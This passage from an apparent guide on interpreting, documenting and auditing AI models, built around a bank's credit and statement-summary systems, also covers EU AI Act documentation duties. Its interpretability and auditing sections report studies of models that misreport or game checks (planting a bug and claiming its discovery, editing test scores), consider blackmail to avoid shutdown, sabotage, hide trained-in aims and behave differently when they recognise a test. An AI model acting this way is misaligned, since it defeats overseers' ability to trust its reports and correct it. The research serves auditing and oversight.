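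To test the lens, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers also split the model's full representation of each concept into the part that the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest, although the readable part typically made up only 6% to 7% of the representation.

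The lens can identify only concepts that a single token can express, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Its developers acknowledge that bad behaviour the model has learned thoroughly might occur without showing up in the lens's output.

An *activation oracle* uses full sentences to answer questions about activations. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle is a copy of the model under study with extra training. The software inserts the recorded activations into reserved places in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Does the customer have a missed payment?" In most of the tests in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), supplying the activations of every token worked better than supplying those of a single token, but the single token worked better in a game about a secret word.

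A fluent answer from an oracle can be wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists hallucinations and vagueness among the problems with oracles. It also warns of *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the original prompt from the activations. The oracle could then answer correctly about Keller by reading her reconstructed statement, even if the model under study had never recognised the missed payment. The bank should therefore ask the same question about statements that the model summarised correctly, and check that the oracle's answers differ.

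Oracles also give no measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested five ways to estimate confidence on four oracles that had to recover a secret word. The best method was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. That suits the bank's question, which has only two answers.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which consists of two language models trained together. One turns activations into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Leaving something important out of the description makes the reconstruction worse, but the process doesn't require every sentence to be true. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't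 Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that descriptions can contain false claims and depend on the layer, so even repeated themes need independent checks.

### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They fitted probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with disguises absent from the training prompts. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect even on the new prompts. A probe using one SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

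A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team therefore reduced its research on SAEs. In a separate study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) similarly found that SAEs sometimes outperformed standard methods on single datasets, but adding them to those methods brought no consistent gain.

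Neither team concluded that SAEs are useless. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which a probe could have exploited. They still recommend SAEs for investigating unexplained failures. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal such flaws too, but in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they call it reasonable to keep working on better SAEs. The strongest reply to the negative results is that the task favoured probes, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to find and had thousands of labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have.

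The bank knows it is looking for missed payments and has labelled examples, so it should use a probe, perhaps as an alarm that flags a statement when the probe detects a missed payment and the summary mentions none. Suppose that 800 of 10,000 statements contain a missed payment and the summaries omit 16 of them. If the probe detects 95% of missed payments and wrongly detects one in 1% of the other statements, the alarm catches about 15 of the omissions and raises 92 false alarms. Officers would read about 107 statements instead of 10,000. The bank has to measure the detection rate on real omissions, because the model may omit a missed payment precisely when its activations don't represent it.

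### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. The organisers know what the flaw is, so they can measure how well auditing works. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training. One such bias favoured chocolate in recipes. The model also learned to hide this aim. Three of the four teams discovered it. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts. The result doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the three teams could also search the training data for clues.

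Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the human teams with language-model agents, which can play the game many times without remembering the answer. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. However, the researchers had developed their agents on the same game.

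Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit it. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

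| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing plain text from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's next message from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus pushing activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The two best tools in the table need no access to activations. White-box tools raised the success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with stronger training against admitting the behaviour. Some white-box tools did well in individual cases. For example, in one group of models that argued against AI regulation, ordinary chat revealed the behaviour in one of 16 runs, SAEs in eight and activation oracles in 14.

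Agents often had the right evidence and failed to use it. In a model that cheated on coding tests, an SAE showed features related to the input format of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. The "honesty" tool made models report faults they didn't have, and agents followed these false leads. Better agents might therefore gain more from the same tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with natural language autoencoders beat the baselines on a different auditing test, even without access to the training data.

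The bank can't tell from these scores how far to trust an audit that finds nothing. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. Behaviour planted through narrow training may also leave clearer traces than behaviour a model picks up by itself.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an auditor received about 2,100 automated test conversations for five models. The team had trained three of the models to sabotage Anthropic's work, and the other two were harmless. The auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, which guessing would achieve about 3% of the time. The automated agent alone exposed only one saboteur. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it did not show up in the averages or the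 overall report. The team had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did, so catching them is a minimum standard for an audit. The audit relied on the models' behaviour and did not examine their internals.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A reasoning model's intermediate steps are output, like its answer, and the model may have relied on something that doesn't appear in them. A loan officer could easily take these steps for an account of how the model reached its answer.

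Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer. They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A too often on new questions, which lowered their accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. If it doesn't change, the model probably didn't need the steps that were removed or altered.

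The bank can run the same tests. It could add the note "previous assessor: low risk" to 200 statements, find which summaries become more favourable, and count how often the reasoning mentions the note in those cases.

Reasoning is still useful evidence when it reveals something bad. One of Treutlein's saboteurs wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage the company, which is a good reason to investigate, whatever else influenced its actions. Reasoning that looks harmless is much weaker evidence. The usefulness of a model's reasoning can also change between versions. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, meaning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The bank should therefore repeat its tests after every update.

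### Internal methods in checks before release

Developers publish the results of their pre-release tests in reports called *system cards*. According to Kane and colleagues, audits of the largest models typically consist of prompting the model and observing its responses. Anthropic has also inspected the inside of its models, mostly to interpret behaviour that the tests had already exposed.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test in which the model received invented search results about the company and didn't mention them in its answer. Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to this case and found the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was processing the results. They concluded that the model had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. For Keller's summary, the bank likewise needs to distinguish between failing to notice something and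 noticing it but leaving it out.

They also examined cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In one, the model failed to find a bug and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared there before any such word appeared in its text. In another, the model edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model entered the numbers. The transcripts showed what the model had done, and the lens added evidence that it wasn't an innocent mistake.

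Internal methods can also show whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an invented scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it described the situation as a test in its reasoning. After the team removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%). In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test explains only part of its good behaviour. The 180 runs used only six prompts, and removing some thirty directions may have had other effects.

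Models may often recognise that they are being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that, on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders showed a model registering that it was being evaluated. A developer who reports good conduct in tests should therefore also report how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

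Researchers have also tried the lens on the model from the 2025 auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its output even when the prompt was a simple multiplication, but never for a version of the model without the hidden aim. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen them in a list of 25, among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

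### Language models built to be readable

Some researchers train models to be easier to inspect. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built *weight-sparse transformers*, in which training forces most weights to zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Because each unit connects to few others, a person can trace a calculation through the model. For example, to close quoted text in a computer program, one model used one unit to detect quotation marks and another to distinguish single from double ones. A later attention step copied the right kind to the end of the text.

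For simple tasks like this, the parts of the sparse model that mattered were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar prediction errors. The researchers checked these parts by switching off everything else and confirming that the model could still do the task. However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of similar ability, and the published models are far too weak to summarise a bank statement.

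Concept-bottleneck language models are closer to practical use. A developer can read or change the concept scores before the model generates each token. Leakage is a risk, as it is in image models, so a model with a score for "missed payment" would still need the tests above.

### What the bank can rely on

An internal finding can support a claim in the bank's documentation if it concerns a named property of one model version and comes with an error rate on new cases. If the claim is about what the model uses to produce its output, such as "The model uses this direction to report missed payments", the finding must also hold up under an intervention. The bank can claim that "The probe detects 95% of missed payments in test statements" without an intervention once it has measured that rate, because the claim concerns only the probe. It can't claim that the model has no hidden behaviours, because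 nobody knows how often the methods described here miss them in ordinary models.

| Use | Findings | What the bank still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Support a documented claim | A probe's error rates; the measured effect of removing a direction or patching an activation; a harmful behaviour that the bank can reproduce | Record the model version, layer, test data and controls; repeat after an update |
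| Direct further testing | SAE features; words from the Jacobian lens; answers from oracles and natural language autoencoders; attribution graphs; suspicious written reasoning; a behaviour that the model learns unusually fast | Turn each into a prediction about outputs, then test it on new statements |
| Remain research | A full account of how a model writes a text; proof that it has no hidden aim; weight-sparse models able to do the bank's work | Leave them out of the evidence for the system |

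## Writing the technical documentation

By now the bank has test results, settings and reasons for its choices, probably scattered across notebooks, emails and developers' memories. The technical documentation brings them together in a file that an authority can check. Under the AI Act, the provider must write it before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and keep it available to authorities for ten years. For credit models, this duty starts in December 2027. A bank stores the file with the records it already keeps under financial services law.

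### What Annex IV covers

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the file for a high-risk system. Point 2 covers design and testing, and these are the parts that concern architecture, parameters and interpretability:

| Point | What the provider must describe | In the credit case |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | The steps of development, including any pre-trained systems from third parties | Which language model summarises bank statements, why the bank chose it, and how the bank adapted it |
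| 2(b) | The general logic; key design choices, with reasons and assumptions; what the system optimises; "the relevance of the different parameters"; expected output; trade-offs | Why a network and not a readable formula, and what that choice costs |
| 2(c) | How the software components fit together; computing resources | Web form, database, credit model, language model, loan officer's screen |
| 2(e) | Technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | Reasons shown beside each estimate; a warning for applicants unlike past borrowers |
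| 2(g) | Test procedures and data; metrics for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination; signed and dated reports | Results on later loans, by group |

The "system architecture" in point 2(c) is the layout of the whole system, so the network's layers belong under 2(b). A provider who describes only the layers can miss faults elsewhere in the system. Suppose the bank's database rounds debt ratios to whole percentages. An applicant with debts of 40.4% of income, two missed payments and ten years in his job has an estimated risk of 20.1% under the bank's formula, so the bank should refuse him. Rounding his debt ratio to 40% lowers the estimate to 19.8%, and he gets the loan.

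Point 2(g) covers "all test reports", which on a plain reading includes tests that the model failed. Under point 7, a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail how it met the requirements. The bank's reasons for its own thresholds belong in that description.

### What "parameters" means

Annex IV doesn't define "parameters", and official texts use the word in at least three ways. The Act's definitions use it for both weights and hyperparameters. In its guide to technical documentation, the Spanish supervisor AESIA (2025) uses it for input features. In the guide's example, the provider of a system that controls an insulin pump chose blood pressure, pulse and blood sugar as parameters and left out blood oxygen because it is hard to measure accurately.

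AESIA also wants the provider to describe the importance of every parameter. That is feasible for three inputs, but not for the seven billion weights of a language model. The weights reading therefore can't be the whole meaning, though a cautious provider should still cover it. For the bank's network, with invented figures, the entry could be:

- *Inputs:* Missed payments have the largest average effect on the log-odds (0.9), followed by debts (0.6) and time in the job (0.3). These are average sizes of Shapley values against all applicants.
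- *Hyperparameters:* The middle layer has four units. With two units, AUC on validation loans fell by 0.009, and with eight it did not improve.
- *Weights:* Training set 21 numbers, which are in the attached file. No single weight has a fixed meaning, because its effect depends on which units are at zero.

For the logistic formula, one table could list both the inputs and their weights. The weight of 0.8 for missed payments is a learned number that also shows how much that input matters, provided the entry gives the units. For a language model, the provider should also document temperature and the other inference settings, since software manuals call those parameters too.

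### Two versions of one entry

The documentation for the credit model should explain why the provider chose a neural network and give accuracy and robustness figures that others can check. The following description does neither, although its first sentence is true: "The system uses a feed-forward neural network with 21 parameters, trained on historical loan data. It achieves high accuracy and robustness."

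A more useful entry would look like this (the details are again invented):

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Network with three inputs, one middle layer of four ReLU units and one output. It estimates the probability of default within a year. The bank refuses applicants above 20%. |
| Alternatives | Logistic regression, an EBM with pair terms, and boosted trees; 36 configurations in all. |
| Evidence | AUC on 6,000 later loans: logistic regression 0.721, EBM 0.738, boosted trees 0.747, network 0.746. The network's lead over the EBM is 0.008 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.014). A one-point error in the debt ratio changed 60 of 10,000 decisions. A verifier proved that another missed payment never lowers the estimate. |
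| Assumptions | New applicants resemble past borrowers. The bank does not know how the people it refused would have repaid. |
| Trade-off | The bank gives up a readable model to rank 8 more of every 1,000 pairs of borrowers correctly. Refusal letters therefore depend on Shapley values, calculated exactly against a fixed reference group. |
| Limits | The network was wrong about 12 of 50 freelancers, against 8% of all test applicants, so officers decide freelancers' applications without it. The bank has no test data from a recession and little evidence on calibration above 20%. |
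| Settings | Loans from 2018 to 2023, data version 7; inputs divided by their standard deviations; learning rate 0.01; batches of 64; 140 passes through the data; seed 11; 64-bit arithmetic; no rounding before the comparison with 20%. Software versions, the weights and their hash (a digital fingerprint of the file) are attached. |

This version is easier to challenge. A supervisor could ask whether 8 pairs in 1,000 justify using an opaque model when the EBM would need no separate explanation method. That objection is fair on these figures, and the short version did not include enough information for anyone to raise it.

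The bank should write the entry when it makes the decision, because people who reconstruct their reasons a year later tend to make the rejected options look worse than they seemed at the time. Software engineers call such entries *architectural decision records*. The appliedAI Institute's *Technical Documentation* page recommends keeping them with the rest of the file, although the Act doesn't require them.

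### Checking the entry against the Spanish guide

AESIA's guide divides Annex IV into small parts and lists what to document for each, so it is convenient for checking for gaps. Under the guide, the provider should document the experiments it ran, how it judged them, and how they affected the choice of model. The bank's entry gives only the number of experiments. To follow the guide's recommendations, the bank would also have to add a diagram of all hardware and software components that marks which ones are AI, and a sample of any outliers that the developers deleted from the data.

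For each trade-off, the guide lists five things to record: the requirements in conflict, why the provider had to compromise, what the compromise does, how it works technically, and its consequences. In the guide's example, the provider of a system that grants public aid accepted slightly more false positives so that fewer families would lose aid by mistake. The bank's entry is too brief by this standard because it doesn't describe how the Shapley calculation works or what happens if an explanation is wrong.

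The guide is not binding, and the December 2025 version predates the omnibus that amended the Act. It also goes beyond Annex IV in places. For example, it calls for the roles and qualifications of the people who built the system, while the annex requires only the provider's name. A provider can reasonably skip some of these extra items but should note why.

### General-purpose models

The vendor of the bank's language model has separate duties because the Act treats such models as *general-purpose AI models*. According to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the documentation under Annex XI is for national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* includes "the architecture and number of parameters" in the information the vendor must give *downstream providers*,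 companies such as the bank that build the model into their own systems.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns both annexes into one form. Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* specifies who receives each item:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
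| Model design, with reasons, in about 100 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures or better | Size band | Size band |
| Training steps and "the relevance of different parameters", in about 400 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the main choices in training, in about 200 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures or better | To one significant figure or better | No |

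The vendor gives downstream providers the items meant for them without waiting for a request. Authorities must ask through the AI Office, state their legal basis, and request only what they strictly need. The form's sample answer about training describes the optimisation method and the number of passes through the data, so "parameters" seems to mean hyperparameters there.

The size bands are wide. One runs from 100 to 500 billion parameters, and the last covers everything above a trillion. It is doubtful that a band satisfies Annex XII, which requires "the number of parameters". According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. But under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

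The form has no fields for numerical precision, default sampling settings or test results. These omissions matter more to the bank than the width of the bands, because all three bear on whether its summaries are reliable. The bank can request the missing information. Signatories promise to give downstream providers further information that they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days, subject to trade secret protection. Providers of some free and open-source models don't have these duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but the bank can count the parameters itself if the weights are public.

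### Why a parameter count says little about robustness

If the bank multiplied the four output weights of its network by ten, the network would still have 21 parameters, but a one-point error in the debt ratio would change the log-odds ten times as much.

Bubeck and Sellke's law links a model's size to its robustness, but its lower limit on sensitivity also depends on the amount of training data, which downstream providers don't get from the form. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the parameter count, so within the band from 100 to 500 billion parameters, it is 2.2 times higher at the bottom than at the top. Even with exact figures, the bank would know only the model's minimum sensitivity, and only if the law's assumptions held.

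Providers should report robustness using test results for the exact version in use, not a parameter count. In Howe and colleagues' spam-detection tests, a much larger model was easier to attack than a small one. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can also change its answers without changing its parameter count.

### Model cards and system cards

Many developers already publish documents about their models. A *model card*, a format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a short summary of a model's intended uses, performance and limitations. System cards are usually much longer and focus on tests done before release. Both are for the public, and the developer largely decides what to include.

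The Annex IV file has to let an authority judge whether the system meets each legal requirement, so it needs material that cards often leave out, such as rejected alternatives and signed test reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that developers tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. The bank can attach the vendor's system card to its own file, but it should label the results as the vendor's claims and add its own tests on bank statements.

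### What developers disclose

The index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Its third edition was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it in October 2026. The 13 companies averaged 40.7, compared with an average of 58 in the previous edition. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter.

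Four indicators in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concern the model itself: its basic properties, a detailed description of its architecture, any models it derives from, and the computing it needs to run. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four. A company can score zero on an indicator and still have disclosed some of the information. To get the point for basic properties, for example, it has to disclose all of the following: the model's size, architecture, components, and types of input and output.

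Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have also signed the EU code in full, so they have promised to document their models' architecture and size for the AI Office, but they publish too little to score a point. The code encourages signatories to consider making this information public, but doesn't require it.

Releasing weights doesn't guarantee openness about everything else. Among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

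### Secrecy and disclosure

Companies have real reasons to withhold some of this. A list of failed experiments would save a competitor the cost of repeating them, and an exact parameter count helps a rival estimate what a model costs to run. Releasing the weights also makes attacks easier. The bank has a smaller version of this problem. If it published its formula, some applicants would work out that claiming ten years in a job could turn a refusal into a loan.

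However, the security argument is weak for general descriptions. An attacker learns little from a twenty-word description of a transformer's architecture, and some attacks need only the model's outputs. An applicant can also guess that more time in a job helps, so the bank has to check employment records whether or not it publishes the formula.

The Act already requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential and secure, so a company can't reasonably cite trade secrets as a reason to give a supervisor an empty file. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, which suggests that some companies can publish far more than most do. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences between companies mainly to how much each prioritizes transparency. But IBM sells mostly to businesses, which may reward openness more than consumers do, so its example doesn't show that disclosure would be inexpensive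 for every company.

Independent researchers don't receive the confidentially filed form, and buyers get only part of it. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that buyers without information on a model's architecture or training often have to judge it by its observed performance and documented behaviour. That makes testing before use and monitoring afterwards more important.

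A vendor that withholds the parameter count does relatively little harm, because the count is a poor predictor of robustness and reliability. It is much worse for the bank if the vendor withholds the model version, the numerical precision or the test methods, because the bank then can't repeat the vendor's tests or tell whether a changed summary comes from a changed model.

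## Auditing the model and checking it again after changes

The bank writes the technical documentation for its own model, so an auditor who had no part in building the model has to check how much of the documentation is true. Her conclusions apply only to the version she examined. The bank therefore also needs rules for what to check again when something changes.

### From claims to a report

The auditor first lists the claims she will test. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, recommends this for audits of AI developers. The developer states its safety claims, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them. The bank's file contains suitable claims, such as an AUC of 0.746 on 6,000 later loans and 60 changed decisions in 10,000 after a one-point error in the debt ratio. If the file also contains the claim that "the network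 is robust", she should ask the bank to replace it with one that a test could disprove.

Next, before she asks for access, she writes down what access she needs for each claim. If the bank refuses any of it, the record shows which claim the refusal affects.

She then tries to reproduce the reported results. She calculates the hash of the weights on the live server and compares it with the one in the file, because otherwise she might audit a network that nobody uses. With the same data, software and 64-bit arithmetic, she should get exactly 60 changed decisions. If she gets 63, something differs from the file, perhaps the version of the data.

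The language model's answers vary, so she can't expect identical figures from it. Suppose the bank claims that 96% of summaries report every missed payment, but only 92% do in her sample of 300 statements. If the true rate were 96%, a result this low would occur about once in a thousand samples, so she should report a discrepancy.

Reproducing a figure on loans that the bank selected confirms only the arithmetic. The auditor should also draw 200 loans at random from the bank's ledger for the test period and check that all of them are in the test set and none are in the training set. If the bank had dropped 2% of the loans from the test set, a sample of this size would have less than a 2% chance of missing all the dropped loans.

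The auditor then runs her own tests without announcing them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw.

She examines the explanations the same way, choosing the refusals and a second reference group herself. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* (2025), consider whether internal auditors can use explanation methods to check compliance, using credit scoring as an example. They answer "it depends", because some methods oversimplify complex models or give inconsistent results. An auditor who relies on attributions therefore has to test the attribution software first.

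Her report should give the result for each claim and list what she could not check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in its post on testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post (METR, 2026). It also listed what it had access to: two versions of the model through an interface, the model's unedited reasoning, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire. The list doesn't include the weights, so readers know METR's conclusions don't rest on them. In its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks, METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on unpublished documents, written answers or interviews.

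### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues distinguish access to the model from "outside-the-box" access, which covers the data, code and records around it. The table applies their distinctions to the bank.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What she can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Error rates and repeatability on inputs she chooses; particular failures | That no other input causes a failure; whether a fault lies in the model or in a filter around it |
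| Output probabilities | Calibration; how close a decision or a token was to changing | Which internal calculation produced the result |
| Weights and activations | Results of gradient attacks; proofs for small networks; what a probe can detect; what further training brings out | How the developer chose the data; which test results it left out |
| Training data and records | Overlap between training and test data; rejected alternatives; failed tests | How the finished model behaves, unless she can also run it |

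An auditor can learn much more about the bank's logistic formula if she sees the probabilities it outputs. If she sees only whether the bank lends or refuses, she can search for the debt ratio at which the decision changes, and ten tries narrow it down to about 0.1 percentage points. By repeating the search for someone with one more missed payment, she learns that a missed payment counts the same as 16 points of debt. But she can't check calibration, because she never sees an estimate. If the software returns unrounded estimates, she can work out the whole formula from four queries. An applicant with zero for every fact gives the constant, and three more queries, each changing one fact, give the weights.

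White-box access helps most clearly with attacks, because auditors can use gradients to guide their search. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed using the weights of an openly available model, then tried on the closed one. They also argue that internal access can support claims that something is absent. For example, if no classifier could recover a user's politics from a model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics than any number of sample chats. This is right in principle, but an auditor can only show that the classifiers she tried failed.

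Later results suggest that weights help less with finding unknown behaviours. In the AuditBench auditing games, the two most successful tools needed no activations, and white-box tools slightly lowered the success rate on the harder models. Neither the argument for training data and records nor the argument for attacks depends on interpretability tools.

An auditor with every other kind of access still needs to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls queries the minimum for an informative audit, because they give concrete evidence about the particular system and work regardless of its internals. It also claims that their results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong, because a language model may recognise a test and behave differently, and a vendor may give auditors a different version from the one it gives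 customers.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "assurance levels" so that readers can tell a light audit from a deep one. The first is the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more unpublished information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, according to the paper.

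### Protecting secrets during an audit

Developers object that an auditor could leak trade secrets or model weights that criminals could misuse. Casper and colleagues quote Google's argument to EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated, but take the risk of leaks seriously and describe three kinds of protection.

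The first is a remote interface that runs the auditor's programs on the developer's servers without letting her copy the weights. In one version, she writes her tests using a mock model and mock data, then submits the tests to run on the real model and data. But innocent-looking results can reveal the weights. In the bank's network, an auditor who sees the four middle units' sums before the cut at zero can work out all 16 numbers in the first layer from only four well-chosen inputs.

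The second is a secure room at the developer's offices, where the auditor has full access but can't take anything away. Nuclear inspectors already work on site in a similar way. The third is legal and includes confidentiality agreements, penalties and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. In a post on its own safeguards, METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information restricted to a small internal group.

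Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to check the summariser as well, without being able to compare its summaries with the originals.

### Effective challenge and vendor models

American banking supervisors call critical review within a bank *effective challenge*. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and other agencies describe it as analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about changes, from development to monitoring. The reviewers need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get changes made. If a validator finds that the network is often wrong about freelancers but the head of lending can ignore her, the challenge isn't effective. Internal auditors generally have the separate task of checking whether the validation was rigorous, without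 repeating it.

The same principles apply when a vendor withholds its code, data or method. The bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing the model's estimates with what borrowers do. It can also adjust the output, for example by adding two percentage points to each estimate if the vendor's estimates have been two points too low.

After a year, the bank can check a secret model's accuracy by counting how many applicants with an estimated 15% risk of default did default, but repayment data won't show which facts led to the refusal of Keller's application. A lender that must state specific reasons therefore needs at least a contract that lets it rerun the vendor's model on altered applications.

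SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will still ask about effective challenge for such tools on safety and soundness grounds. Preparing an answer has little downside for the bank.

### Who can demand access

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out its own *conformity assessment*, the check that the system meets the requirements. EU law doesn't require an outside auditor to approve the bank's credit model. The supervising authority can demand the documentation and the data used for training and testing. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and the other checks have proved insufficient.

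The European Commission has had stronger powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request technical documentation, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In May 2026, EU officials still depended on companies to offer them access. OpenAI had offered access to one model, but talks with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

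The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set on safety, security and independent evaluations, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". (He dates them to 24 August, Mondaq to 29 August.) If the answers are inadequate, the office can take the much stronger step of evaluating a model itself. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

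In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California is to have a registry of auditors.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising serious concerns.

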